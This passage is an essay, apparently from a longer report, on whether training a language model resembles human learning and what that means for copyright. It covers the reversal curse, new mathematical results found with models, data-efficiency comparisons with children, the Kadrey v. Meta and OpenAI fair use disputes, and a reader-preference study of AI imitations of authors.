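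This may happen because a training step on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but nothing in the calculation requires A to become more probable after B. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger datasets don't solve the problem. Many facts are rare even among trillions of tokens, so a model may never see them in the other order.

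The failure seems to come from how models store facts, since they can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts. The model answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but scored close to zero after being fine-tuned on the same dataset. When the researchers had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training data, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as the model with the dataset in its prompt. Fine-tuning alone also did somewhat better than chance when the reversed fact belonged to a larger body of connected facts, as real facts usually do.

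Other fixes change the training task. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in. This taught the models to reverse facts, but only if the training sometimes required them to predict the name or term that normally came first. The models' internal states suggested that they stored a fact and its reverse separately, rather than as one piece of knowledge that works both ways.

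These experiments are evidence that models don't learn from a sentence what a person would, but they don't show that models keep only the wording. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact and tested it with phrasings it hadn't seen, so its correct answers didn't depend on any particular sentence. The model had learned something more abstract than a sentence but less useful than a fact a person knows, and copyright would not protect it.

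### Good predictions from the wrong rules

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton later explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on orbits in simulated solar systems would learn Newton's explanation. The model learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen.

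They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A model whose predictions already depended on something like Newton's law should have needed few examples to predict the force well. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else. Similarly, when the researchers gave new tasks to models trained on the board game Othello, the models' answers tended to depend on which moves were legal next rather than on the full position on the board. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the laws of gravity failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and sets out to explain why.

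In Vafa's experiment, the model had no grasp of gravity but wasn't copying orbits, since it could predict new ones. Critics sometimes argue that models must be copying what they write because they don't understand it, and this result is a counterexample. A chatbot's prose might likewise come from thousands of shallow patterns that amount to a poor sort of understanding, but that many writers share and nobody owns.

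Newer models are much better, but they still make mistakes that people rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four variants, and the best five averaged 85.8 percent when a group counted only if the model got all four variants right on each of four tries.

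Even a small rate of random error would produce much of this drop. Someone who makes random mistakes 3 percent of the time will get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The researchers had also chosen questions that at least one model had failed. On a single try, individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, and the best models did better than that.

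The kinds of mistakes are more revealing than the overall scores. People were least accurate in mathematics and logic and most accurate with pictures, while the models showed the reverse order. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. In about 8 percent, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. These shares are approximate because another model classified the errors. One would expect a system that relies on memorized text to answer the familiar riddle, but people do something similar. When the researchers asked about a historical event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

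### New mathematics

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question that nobody had answered. Mathematics offers the clearest cases, because experts know which problems are open and can check a solution.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He found a grid that gives somewhat more than n pairs, and he came to believe that no arrangement could do much better. He conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε above 0. In a simplified version of the proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to refute the conjecture.

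*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) collects nine mathematicians' comments on the model's proof. Erdős's grid uses points with whole-number coordinates, which one can treat as numbers of the form a + bi. The model replaced these with a series of increasingly complicated number systems. Most of the tools for doing so were already in the literature, and Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's own. Timothy Gowers suspects that a fairly short list of hints would have led an expert to it, but he would still have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Arul Shankar goes further and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

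*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a research program built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that arrived at the central structure of the solution without internet access. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's model was just lucky, and supports Gowers's view that the ingredients were available to anyone with enough patience and broad enough knowledge of the literature.

So the model did recombine existing material, but the material was mathematical ideas, which mathematicians also recombine and copyright doesn't protect. Two of the nine mathematicians had complaints that copyright doesn't address. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that OpenAI's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. Colleagues would have assumed that a person who left this work out didn't know of it, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. Victor Wang asks whether the mathematicians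 Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose papers the model probably drew on, expected an AI company to use them for a headline result with money at stake. These complaints about credit and consent are reasonable, but they would support a duty to cite sources more easily than a right to forbid training.

The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but which sends three different points to the same place. No map can undo this one, because it would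 have to send one point back to three. Alpöge credited the map to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that anyone can check the refutation by hand. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructed others in every higher dimension with help from the same model. The two-dimensional case remains open.

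Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture is strong evidence that a model can produce something new, but weaker evidence about how it does so. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of AI. He then set out to show how to find a counterexample with very elementary mathematics.

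The two results refute the general claim that models can only rearrange what people have already written. They are weak evidence about fiction, though, because a proof is valuable for its ideas, which anyone may restate in different words, while a novel's value lies largely in its words and scenes. They don't show whether a particular chatbot's story borrows another writer's scenes.

### Images that depend on no single artist

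Ideally, one would test whether an output draws on a particular work by retraining the model without that work and seeing what changes. This applies Feldman's comparison to whole pictures or texts. MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains that repeating it for each of millions of images would take far too much computing.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, proposed a way around the problem for diffusion image generators. They build a model from many components, each trained on a different part of the data. Switching off every component trained on a given picture removes all of that picture's influence without retraining. In August 2026 they published results from the method in *Nature Communications*. According to Gizmodo, they built about two dozen models, trained on anything from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of images. They trained one on public-domain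 works by 744 artists. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, shows a picture from that model beside the versions it would have produced with each artist left out in turn.

Dai and Gifford found that the more images a model had trained on, the harder it was to connect an output to any of them, an effect they call attribution decay. With large training sets, they could not trace most outputs to particular images, as reported in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026).

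The finding counts against the theory that image generators make collages. If a picture contained a piece of one artist's painting, removing that artist's work from the training data should usually change the picture. Developers can also use the finding to defend individual outputs, since it is hard to say that a picture copies an artist if the model would have produced the same picture without that artist's work.

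But removing one artist at a time can miss what several artists have in common. If fifty painters in the dataset had copied the same composition, removing any one of them would change little, even if the output reproduced the composition exactly. A result about most outputs also allows exceptions, such as the near-copies that Carlini's team extracted from Stable Diffusion. And a model trained on none of the 744 artists would not have produced such pictures, so the contribution that Dai and Gifford could not assign to anyone still came from the artists as a group, although a group can't sue for infringement of a style.

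### Between idea and expression

In a 1930 case about a stage play and a film, Judge Learned Hand observed that one can describe a play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more and more of what happens. At some point the description covers only ideas, which anyone may use, and Hand thought nobody could ever say exactly where that point was.

Training picks up patterns at all these levels. A training step on a detective novel raises the probability of its exact wording, but it may also raise the probability of short sentences, chapters that end on a question, a detective who drinks, and a confession that turns out to be false. The author can own the paragraphs and may own the detective, if the character is distinctive enough. Anyone may use the short sentences, the chapter endings and the false confession by itself, though the confession might be protected as part of a detailed sequence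 of events. Training reduces the same loss for all of them, and that loss doesn't distinguish what the author owns from what anyone may use.

The size of the pieces a model recombines therefore matters more than whether it "only recombines" what it has read. All English prose recombines words and stock phrases, and copyright doesn't protect these. A story assembled from such fragments would usually not infringe any copyright, while one that combined the plot of one novel with the characters of another might infringe both, even if every sentence were new.

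This also limits what developers can conclude from evidence of generalization. A model that can retell a protected plot in fresh sentences has generalized beyond the text in an obvious sense, but the retelling may still infringe copyright. An exact-match test would miss this kind of copying, so authors who suspect it have to compare characters and events, as they would with a human writer.

Suppose a chatbot writes a thriller with the same sequence of twists as an earlier novel, and a court can compare it with the output of a model trained without that novel. If the twists disappear, that is good evidence that they came from the novel, and the court must decide whether they are protected. If only the thriller's terse style disappears, the novel influenced the output without infringement, because style by itself is mostly unprotected. If the twists remain, they may be common to the genre,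 or the model may have learned them from reviews and summaries of the novel, in which case they still came indirectly from its author. Retraining existing commercial models for this comparison would be very expensive, so courts will probably have to rely on how similar the works are and whether the novel was in the dataset.

The claim that a model has learned ideas is strongest when its training data is large and varied, because a pattern found in thousands of books is unlikely to be one author's expression. The claim gets weaker as the data narrows. If a company fine-tunes a model on one crime writer's twelve novels, the patterns the novels share include the writer's detective, recurring villain and favourite plots, as well as the style. The model could learn all of these without memorizing any page.

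## How much data people and models need, and how each learns from it

A child in a talkative American home hears about 20,000 words a day, or about 95 million by age 13. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 27 trillion words. Critics of the learning analogy can cite this gap as a sign that training and human learning are different processes. The gap also matters to the question of paying writers, because a developer that needs trillions of words depends heavily on writers as a group but hardly at all on any one of them.

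### Counting the words

The daily figure comes from the LENA Research Foundation, which records parents and children with wearable devices for 16 hours at a time. Education Week (2015) reported the foundation's estimate that children who hear a lot of language hear 22 million words by age three, while disadvantaged children hear half as many or fewer. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives a wider range of about 100,000 to about a million words a month. At those rates, a child hears between 16 million and 156 million words by age 13, so 100 million is a reasonable round number for a child who hears plenty of speech. Reading adds more, and Frank's rough upper limit for a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week is 400 million words.

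According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. At three quarters of a word per token, the comparison with a 13-year-old is:

36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

27 trillion ÷ 100 million = 270,000

The models therefore trained on about 270,000 times as many words as the child had heard. The ratio is about 68,000 for Frank's keen 20-year-old reader and about 1.7 million for a 13-year-old at his lower limit. These figures are rough, partly because three quarters of a word per token is an average for English, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Qwen3's training set is not unusually large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion tokens.

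### The same number of words

The ratio compares learners with very different abilities. Large language models can write in dozens of languages, debug software and summarize a tax treaty, and no 13-year-old can do all of that. A fairer test would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and measure what it learns.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organizers' own training collection is closer to what children hear than ordinary web data is. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), about 56 percent of the first edition's text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent came from sources intended or suitable for children.

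The models do best on grammar. One test presents pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 competition did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trailed both the Llama model and people on broader tests of language understanding, and scored little better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. The paper also describes a separate study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognizing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

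A model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, which weakens the claim that machines need trillions of words to learn a language. The model still had an advantage over a child, because the rules allowed it to go through the whole text ten times, and a child doesn't hear years of speech repeated.

The fourth edition, in 2026, added a multilingual track with tests in English, Dutch and Chinese, according to BabyLM. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the grammar test was 80.75 percent on May 6, 2026, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One multilingual entry, *Qwenfant* (2026), scored 11 points above its baseline, partly because a larger model had summarized and translated the training text. The larger model had learned from far more text than the contest allows, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model can learn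 from 100 million words.

Another objection to the ratio is that it counts only the slow part of a model's learning. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Training might then be comparable to everything that prepares a person to learn, and the prompt to a single lesson.

Models seem to need a great deal of data before they can learn from examples in a prompt. The BabyLM organizers considered testing entries with prompts but decided against it, because the models had seen too little text to learn from examples reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 19 to 38 times a child's 100 million words. Frank points out that even children who hear very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

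### Learning words from one child's view

People also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as many bytes of data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text.

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a machine could learn from what one child saw and heard. A boy in an English-speaking family had worn a head-mounted camera for a couple of hours a week, starting when he was six months old. From 61 hours of the video, the researchers paired what people said with what the camera showed at that moment. They trained two connected networks, one for pictures and one for words, to produce similar lists of numbers when a picture and a remark went together and different lists when the two did not match.

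The researchers tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only slightly higher on the same pictures, at 66.7 percent.

That comparison favors the small model, because the test pictures came from the boy's own surroundings. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) extended the experiment to about 500 hours of video from three children. A model trained on one set of the boy's videos and tested on pictures from another set still scored 57.1 percent, so it had learned more than the particular frames it was trained on. With photographs of objects on plain white backgrounds, models trained on his videos scored 36 to 37 percent,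 and models trained on the other two children's videos scored 30 and 28 percent, barely above chance.

The quality of the examples seemed to matter as much as their number. Training on about 3.5 times as much of the boy's data raised his model's score only to 63.2 percent. The worst-scoring model was trained on another child's videos, in which many of the adults' remarks were unrelated to what the camera showed. A ratio of word counts does not reflect the difference between a word spoken while a child is holding the object and the same word on a web page.

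These experiments are good evidence that a fairly general learning program can connect common nouns to objects without internet-scale data. They are weaker evidence about how children do it, because the researchers gave the program still frames and tidy transcripts and let it go over them up to 100 times.

Sight cannot fully explain why children learn language so efficiently either, because blind children also learn to talk fluently. The BabyLM competition provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In its first three editions, teams could train models on pictures as well as text, and the models trained on both generally did worse, possibly because of how the organizers had supplied the images.

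Frank offers two further explanations. People talk with children, often in simplified language, and the children can answer, whereas a model in training only predicts text that strangers wrote for other readers. Also, evolution shaped the child's brain before birth. Researchers disagree about whether evolution supplied knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects and people, or only a brain that learns quickly. A model starts with random parameters and has no equivalent of evolution, so one could reasonably count evolution as part of human training. This explains why models need more data than people, but it doesn't reduce the number of books that developers copy.

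### Training on less text

Developers have their own reasons to want models that learn from less data. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited. The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text, but *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the benefit shrinks after about four passes and eventually almost disappears.

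Other methods do better by spending more computing power on each word. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes with much larger models, stronger limits on fitting quirks of the data, and ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. It estimated that an ordinary method would need about five times as many tokens to match what this combination could achieve with 200 million. A small model trained to imitate the ensemble kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in data from a similar approach, for models trained on 100 million tokens.

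If a tenfold saving carried over to the largest models, a developer in Alibaba's position would still need 2.7 trillion words, or 27,000 times what the child had heard. The results so far come from small datasets, and the gain at larger sizes is a prediction. But they do show that developers now use so much text partly because of a choice made when text was cheap and computing power was scarce.

### Error signals in brains and machines

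A difference in how much data people and models need would be easier to interpret if scientists knew how brains learn. In a model's training step, the software calculates the slope of the loss for every parameter by backpropagation. It starts from the error in the model's output and works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to that error.

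Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains use backpropagation. Most connections between brain cells carry signals in only one direction. A brain could send errors back along other connections, but backpropagation would require their strengths to match those of the forward connections, and nobody has found a mechanism that keeps them matched. The biologist Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

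In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed a way the brain could achieve roughly what backpropagation does, using only information available at each cell. Feedback connections would nudge cells towards a better response, and each cell would then adjust its connections according to the difference between its activity before and after the nudge. Experiments have yet to establish that brains do this.

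Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024) argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that brains learn on a different principle from backpropagation. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon, but one day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that led from the sight of the river to the sound, and because the smell depends on some of the same connections, the bear would also expect less salmon. On the principle Song's team proposed, the network first settles into the pattern of activity it should have had and only then changes its connections to fit, so the bear still expects salmon. In simulations, this method learned better from small amounts of data and interfered less with earlier learning. It also matched the results of several experiments on people and rats. If brains do learn this way, that may partly explain why people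 need less data than models.

Artificial networks can lose what they have learned when they are trained on something new, a well-known weakness called interference. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to digits and then trained it to add two. It soon lost nearly everything it had learned about adding one. Children who move on to a new times table may get muddled, but they don't lose the old one. According to an influential theory from 1995, the brain avoids this by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them to the rest of the cortex over time, mixed with older ones. Developers get a similar effect by shuffling their data and including old material in later training. Even so, the *Hubble* models lost passages that had appeared only early in training.

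Other researchers compare the results of learning instead of the mechanism. They record brain activity while people read or listen to sentences, give the same sentences to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the recorded activity from the model's internal numbers. Then they test the formula on new sentences. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models this way and found that in some datasets the best ones predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted, given the noise in the recordings. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on only 100 million words did about as well as models trained on far more, so the resemblance doesn't depend on training with more text than a person could take in.

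Those scores may overstate the likeness. Some of Schrimpf's models predicted brain activity fairly well before any training. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced the untrained models' success to the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. Even a prediction that doesn't depend on such cues shows only that the brain and the model respond to some of the same features of language, not that they learned to do so in the same way.

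This kind of research may eventually settle whether "learning" is a good scientific term for training, but a model that processed sentences just as a brain does might still be able to reproduce a novel word for word.

### What one novel contributes

Copyright has never charged slow readers more than quick ones, so a model's inefficiency is not a reason for liability in itself.

The gap matters more for what it implies about how much models depend on what they are trained on. A child comes to a first book with an evolved brain and years of seeing and doing things, while a language model gets nearly everything it can do from its data, much of which is other people's writing. Developers plainly owe a great deal to writers as a group, but a single 100,000-word novel would make up one part in 270 million of a training set the size of Qwen3's.

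That fraction wouldn't help a developer under the third fair use factor, the amount used, because section 107 measures the amount "in relation to the copyrighted work as a whole", not to the training set. A developer has a better argument in the need for data, which Judge Alsup accepted in *Bartz* as a reason for copying whole books.

But a model that needs billions of words doesn't need any particular 100,000 of them. If leaving out one novel would change nothing, the developer could have left it out, and in *ROSS* the Third Circuit refused to treat ease as a justification for copying. Every other novelist could make the same argument, though, and if they all succeeded, the developer would have no modern novels. The outcome depends on whether a court asks if the developer needed this book or books of this kind. The broader question seems fairer when thousands of authors sue together, since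 their case is about the whole collection.

A developer who claims to need unlicensed novels would have to explain why freely available text isn't enough. In 2025 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train models with 7 billion parameters that performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. This is good evidence that a developer can build a useful model without unlicensed novels, but much weaker evidence that one could match the best current models, which are far more capable than those early Llamas.

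Training methods that need less data would make it easier to rely on licensed books. They could also lead models to memorize more, because they go over the same text many times. A model trained for dozens of passes on 10,000 licensed novels might reproduce more of them than a model trained once on ten million books, so a licence would have to cover that risk.

### Paying authors separately or together

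Suppose 1,000 thrillers exist and a model can learn to write a decent one from any 900 of them. Removing a single thriller from the full set makes no difference, so paying authors for what each book adds to the other 999 would give every author nothing. But without any thrillers, the model couldn't write one. If the skill is worth $1 million to the developer, dividing that equally would give each author $1,000. The two results differ because the books can substitute for one another.

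This is why individual claims based on contribution are weak and a collective claim is stronger. Some authors still have better individual claims. If a developer repeated a book many times in the training data or fine-tuned a model on one writer's novels, that writer's contribution may be large enough to measure. An author whose work was copied illegally can also seek damages without proving any effect on the model, because US courts can award a fixed sum per infringed work if the owner registered the copyright in time.

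People also depend collectively on earlier work. A crime novelist learns the genre from hundreds of books and could have managed without any one of them, but hardly anyone thinks the novelist owes earlier crime writers a group royalty. So this dependence doesn't show that a developer owes authors anything unless something else distinguishes the developer from the novelist, such as its products' effect on authors' markets or a reason for allowing free learning that applies only to people.

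If lawmakers accepted such a difference, the levies many countries charge on copying equipment would be a natural model. Developers would pay into a fund, and a body like Germany's GEMA would distribute it. Dividing the money by word count would give very little to anyone. From a $1 billion fund for a training set as large as Qwen3's, the 100,000-word novel would earn about $3.70. Payment by word count would also treat a page of a prize-winning novel the same as a page of forum posts, although Anthropic valued books for their good writing.

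A better formula would need information that developers seldom publish. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation for 41 releases of models that anyone can download, using criteria from an established transparency index. Developers adequately disclosed the amount of training data for 37 of the releases, but adequately broke it down by subject area for only three. An author can therefore usually learn how many trillions of tokens went into a model, but not what share of them came from novels. Meta named the sources and proportions for its first Llama model but gave only broader categories for Llama 3.1.

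## Whether speed and scale change what learning may be allowed to do

A student who learns to write from crime novels becomes one more competitor for their authors, while a model trained on the same novels lets anyone produce crime fiction in any quantity and in a fraction of the time. Authors can object to this even if the model learned exactly as the student did. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Chhabria raised this objection to Judge Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write.

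### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on June 25, 2025, in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. But he wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

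Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt" because one person with a model can generate countless competing works with very little of the time and creativity that a human author needs. He also thought that models and people take in books differently, but he said so in reply to law professors supporting the authors. They had argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria answered that people don't read by predicting missing words billions of times, and that a tool anyone can use may multiply creative expression far more than teaching individuals does. The scale of the technology therefore helped Meta on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying, although it is also the basis of his objection under the fourth, the effect on the market.

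Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- **Copied output.** A model might give users the book itself. Neither side's expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama, though Cooper and colleagues' tests suggest that one version had memorized a good deal of one of them.
- **Lost licence fees.** The authors might have charged Meta for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an owner always loses the fee for the very use in dispute.
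- **Market dilution.** Readers might buy non-infringing AI-written books instead of the authors' books.

Chhabria thought authors would often win on dilution. A reader who buys a romance novel by a model instead of one by a person has still replaced one with the other. He expected the harm to vary by author. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not. He considered Agatha Christie's sales safe, but thought AI-written mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to go on writing. He wrote that earlier courts had not had to worry about this kind of harm because a single similar book rarely does much damage.

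The thirteen authors had hardly mentioned dilution. It was not in their complaint or their own motion, and their expert only briefly discussed reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert had looked at sales shortly after the release of Llama 3 and found no discernible effect. Chhabria listed what the authors had left unanswered:

1. Can Llama write such books, or will it be able to soon?
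2. Do the AI-written books on sale compete with these authors' books, such as Silverman's memoir?
3. How many sales do the authors lose to them?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers couldn't train on copyrighted books?

The hardest question is how much of the harm Meta's copying caused. A model trained only on old and openly licensed books might also write romance novels that sell, and Meta's copying would then be responsible only for the harm beyond what that model would cause. Chhabria expected this additional harm to be large, because there was plenty of evidence that books make models more creative and better at long texts. But he had no measurement of it and would not decide the case on speculation.

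The ruling binds only those thirteen authors, and since Meta won, the passages on dilution did not decide the case. Chhabria thought that developers who lost such a case would buy licences rather than stop training models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to pirate libraries, and it expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

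### Outputs as a separate use

The U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on September 1, 2026, in the *Statement of Interest of the United States*. This was apparently the federal government's first direct intervention in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Sag's *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) points out that Judge Stein is free to ignore the statement.

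The Justice Department argues that a court must assess each use of a work separately. Training doesn't show the public anything, so it can't replace a book. An output may infringe if it is substantially similar to a protected work, and a court can deal with that output when someone complains. Copyright doesn't protect genres, so an output that isn't substantially similar is free to compete with the original.

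The first part of this argument is hard to apply consistently. To explain why training is transformative, the department points to the emails, translations and skits that people will write with the model, which are all outputs. It also asks the court to count the public benefits of those outputs under the fourth factor. A court that counts the benefits should also count the harms, unless harms of that kind are irrelevant under copyright law. Four weeks later, in *ROSS*, the Third Circuit judged training by the finished product.

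The department therefore depends on its second claim, that competition from non-infringing works doesn't count. This claim has good support in *Google Books*, which binds Stein. The Second Circuit accepted that a search tool might cost authors some sales but still found fair use, because the tool offered no significant substitute for their expression. But Google's tool only showed pieces of existing books, so the court had no reason to consider a tool that writes new ones.

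To show the consequences of Chhabria's theory, the U.S. Department of Justice cites Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department says Chhabria's logic would have made her liable to Hemingway each time she published something. The example is well chosen because Didion made copies and didn't merely read. But the theory wouldn't make her liable, because competition from one writer would do Hemingway little harm. The example does show that, under the theory, the same copying for the same purpose could be lawful for a slow writer and unlawful for a fast one. The fourth factor has always made the lawfulness of copying depend partly on its effects, so this result is less odd than it sounds.

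### Ordinary competition and collective harm

Dilution has become one of the main issues in the OpenAI case. At least 44 of the 56 outside briefs discuss it, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). OpenAI (2026) calls the theory "not legally cognizable", meaning that the law doesn't recognize the harm. The Association of American Publishers says its members could lose revenue and visibility to large numbers of AI-written books built on theirs. Entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that as models improved, genre writers would worry more about losing their place on Amazon. The quotation is evidence that someone at the company foresaw the competition, but not that it has happened.

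Authors Alliance, which Kang writes for, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a scholar might copy 500 romance novels to work out why they sell, then publish a guide to writing them. If the guide works, thousands of new romances may compete with the originals, whose authors could cite dilution against the scholar. Chhabria confined his theory to technology that can generate "literally millions" of works, but a later court could easily lower that number.

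The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, says that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market. It has also opposed the theory that such competition counts as copyright harm in other cases, including the music company Concord's suit against Anthropic, in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). A law review article, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, similarly criticizes the Copyright Office for finding harm in new works simply because they share a genre with old ones.

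Sag sees a different problem, a mismatch between individual rights and collective harms. A model hardly depends on any one author's novels, so each author loses almost nothing from the copying of their own work, however much authors lose together. The fourth fair use factor partly addresses this, because the Supreme Court tells judges to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which lets them add up many small effects. That helps to show that a collective harm can count against fair use, but not how much any one author should receive.

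### Readers choose between people and models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI writing can compete with skilled human writing. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing $75 per passage to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the new passage.

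GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. In a second test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. They left the passages that the writers and models had to imitate out of the training data.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage. The percentages for prompted models follow from the odds ratios in the paper.

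| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Odds ratios make these preferences look larger than they are. When trained writers judged style, they chose the fine-tuned models' passages about three times out of four, but the odds ratio was 8.16, which could be misread as eight times out of nine. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74 to 0.26) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26 to 0.74), which gives about 8.1. The general readers also disagreed with one another a great deal, and in some comparisons they agreed barely more often than chance.

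Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison leaves out the work of turning raw AI text into a coherent novel, which could easily cost more than the text itself.

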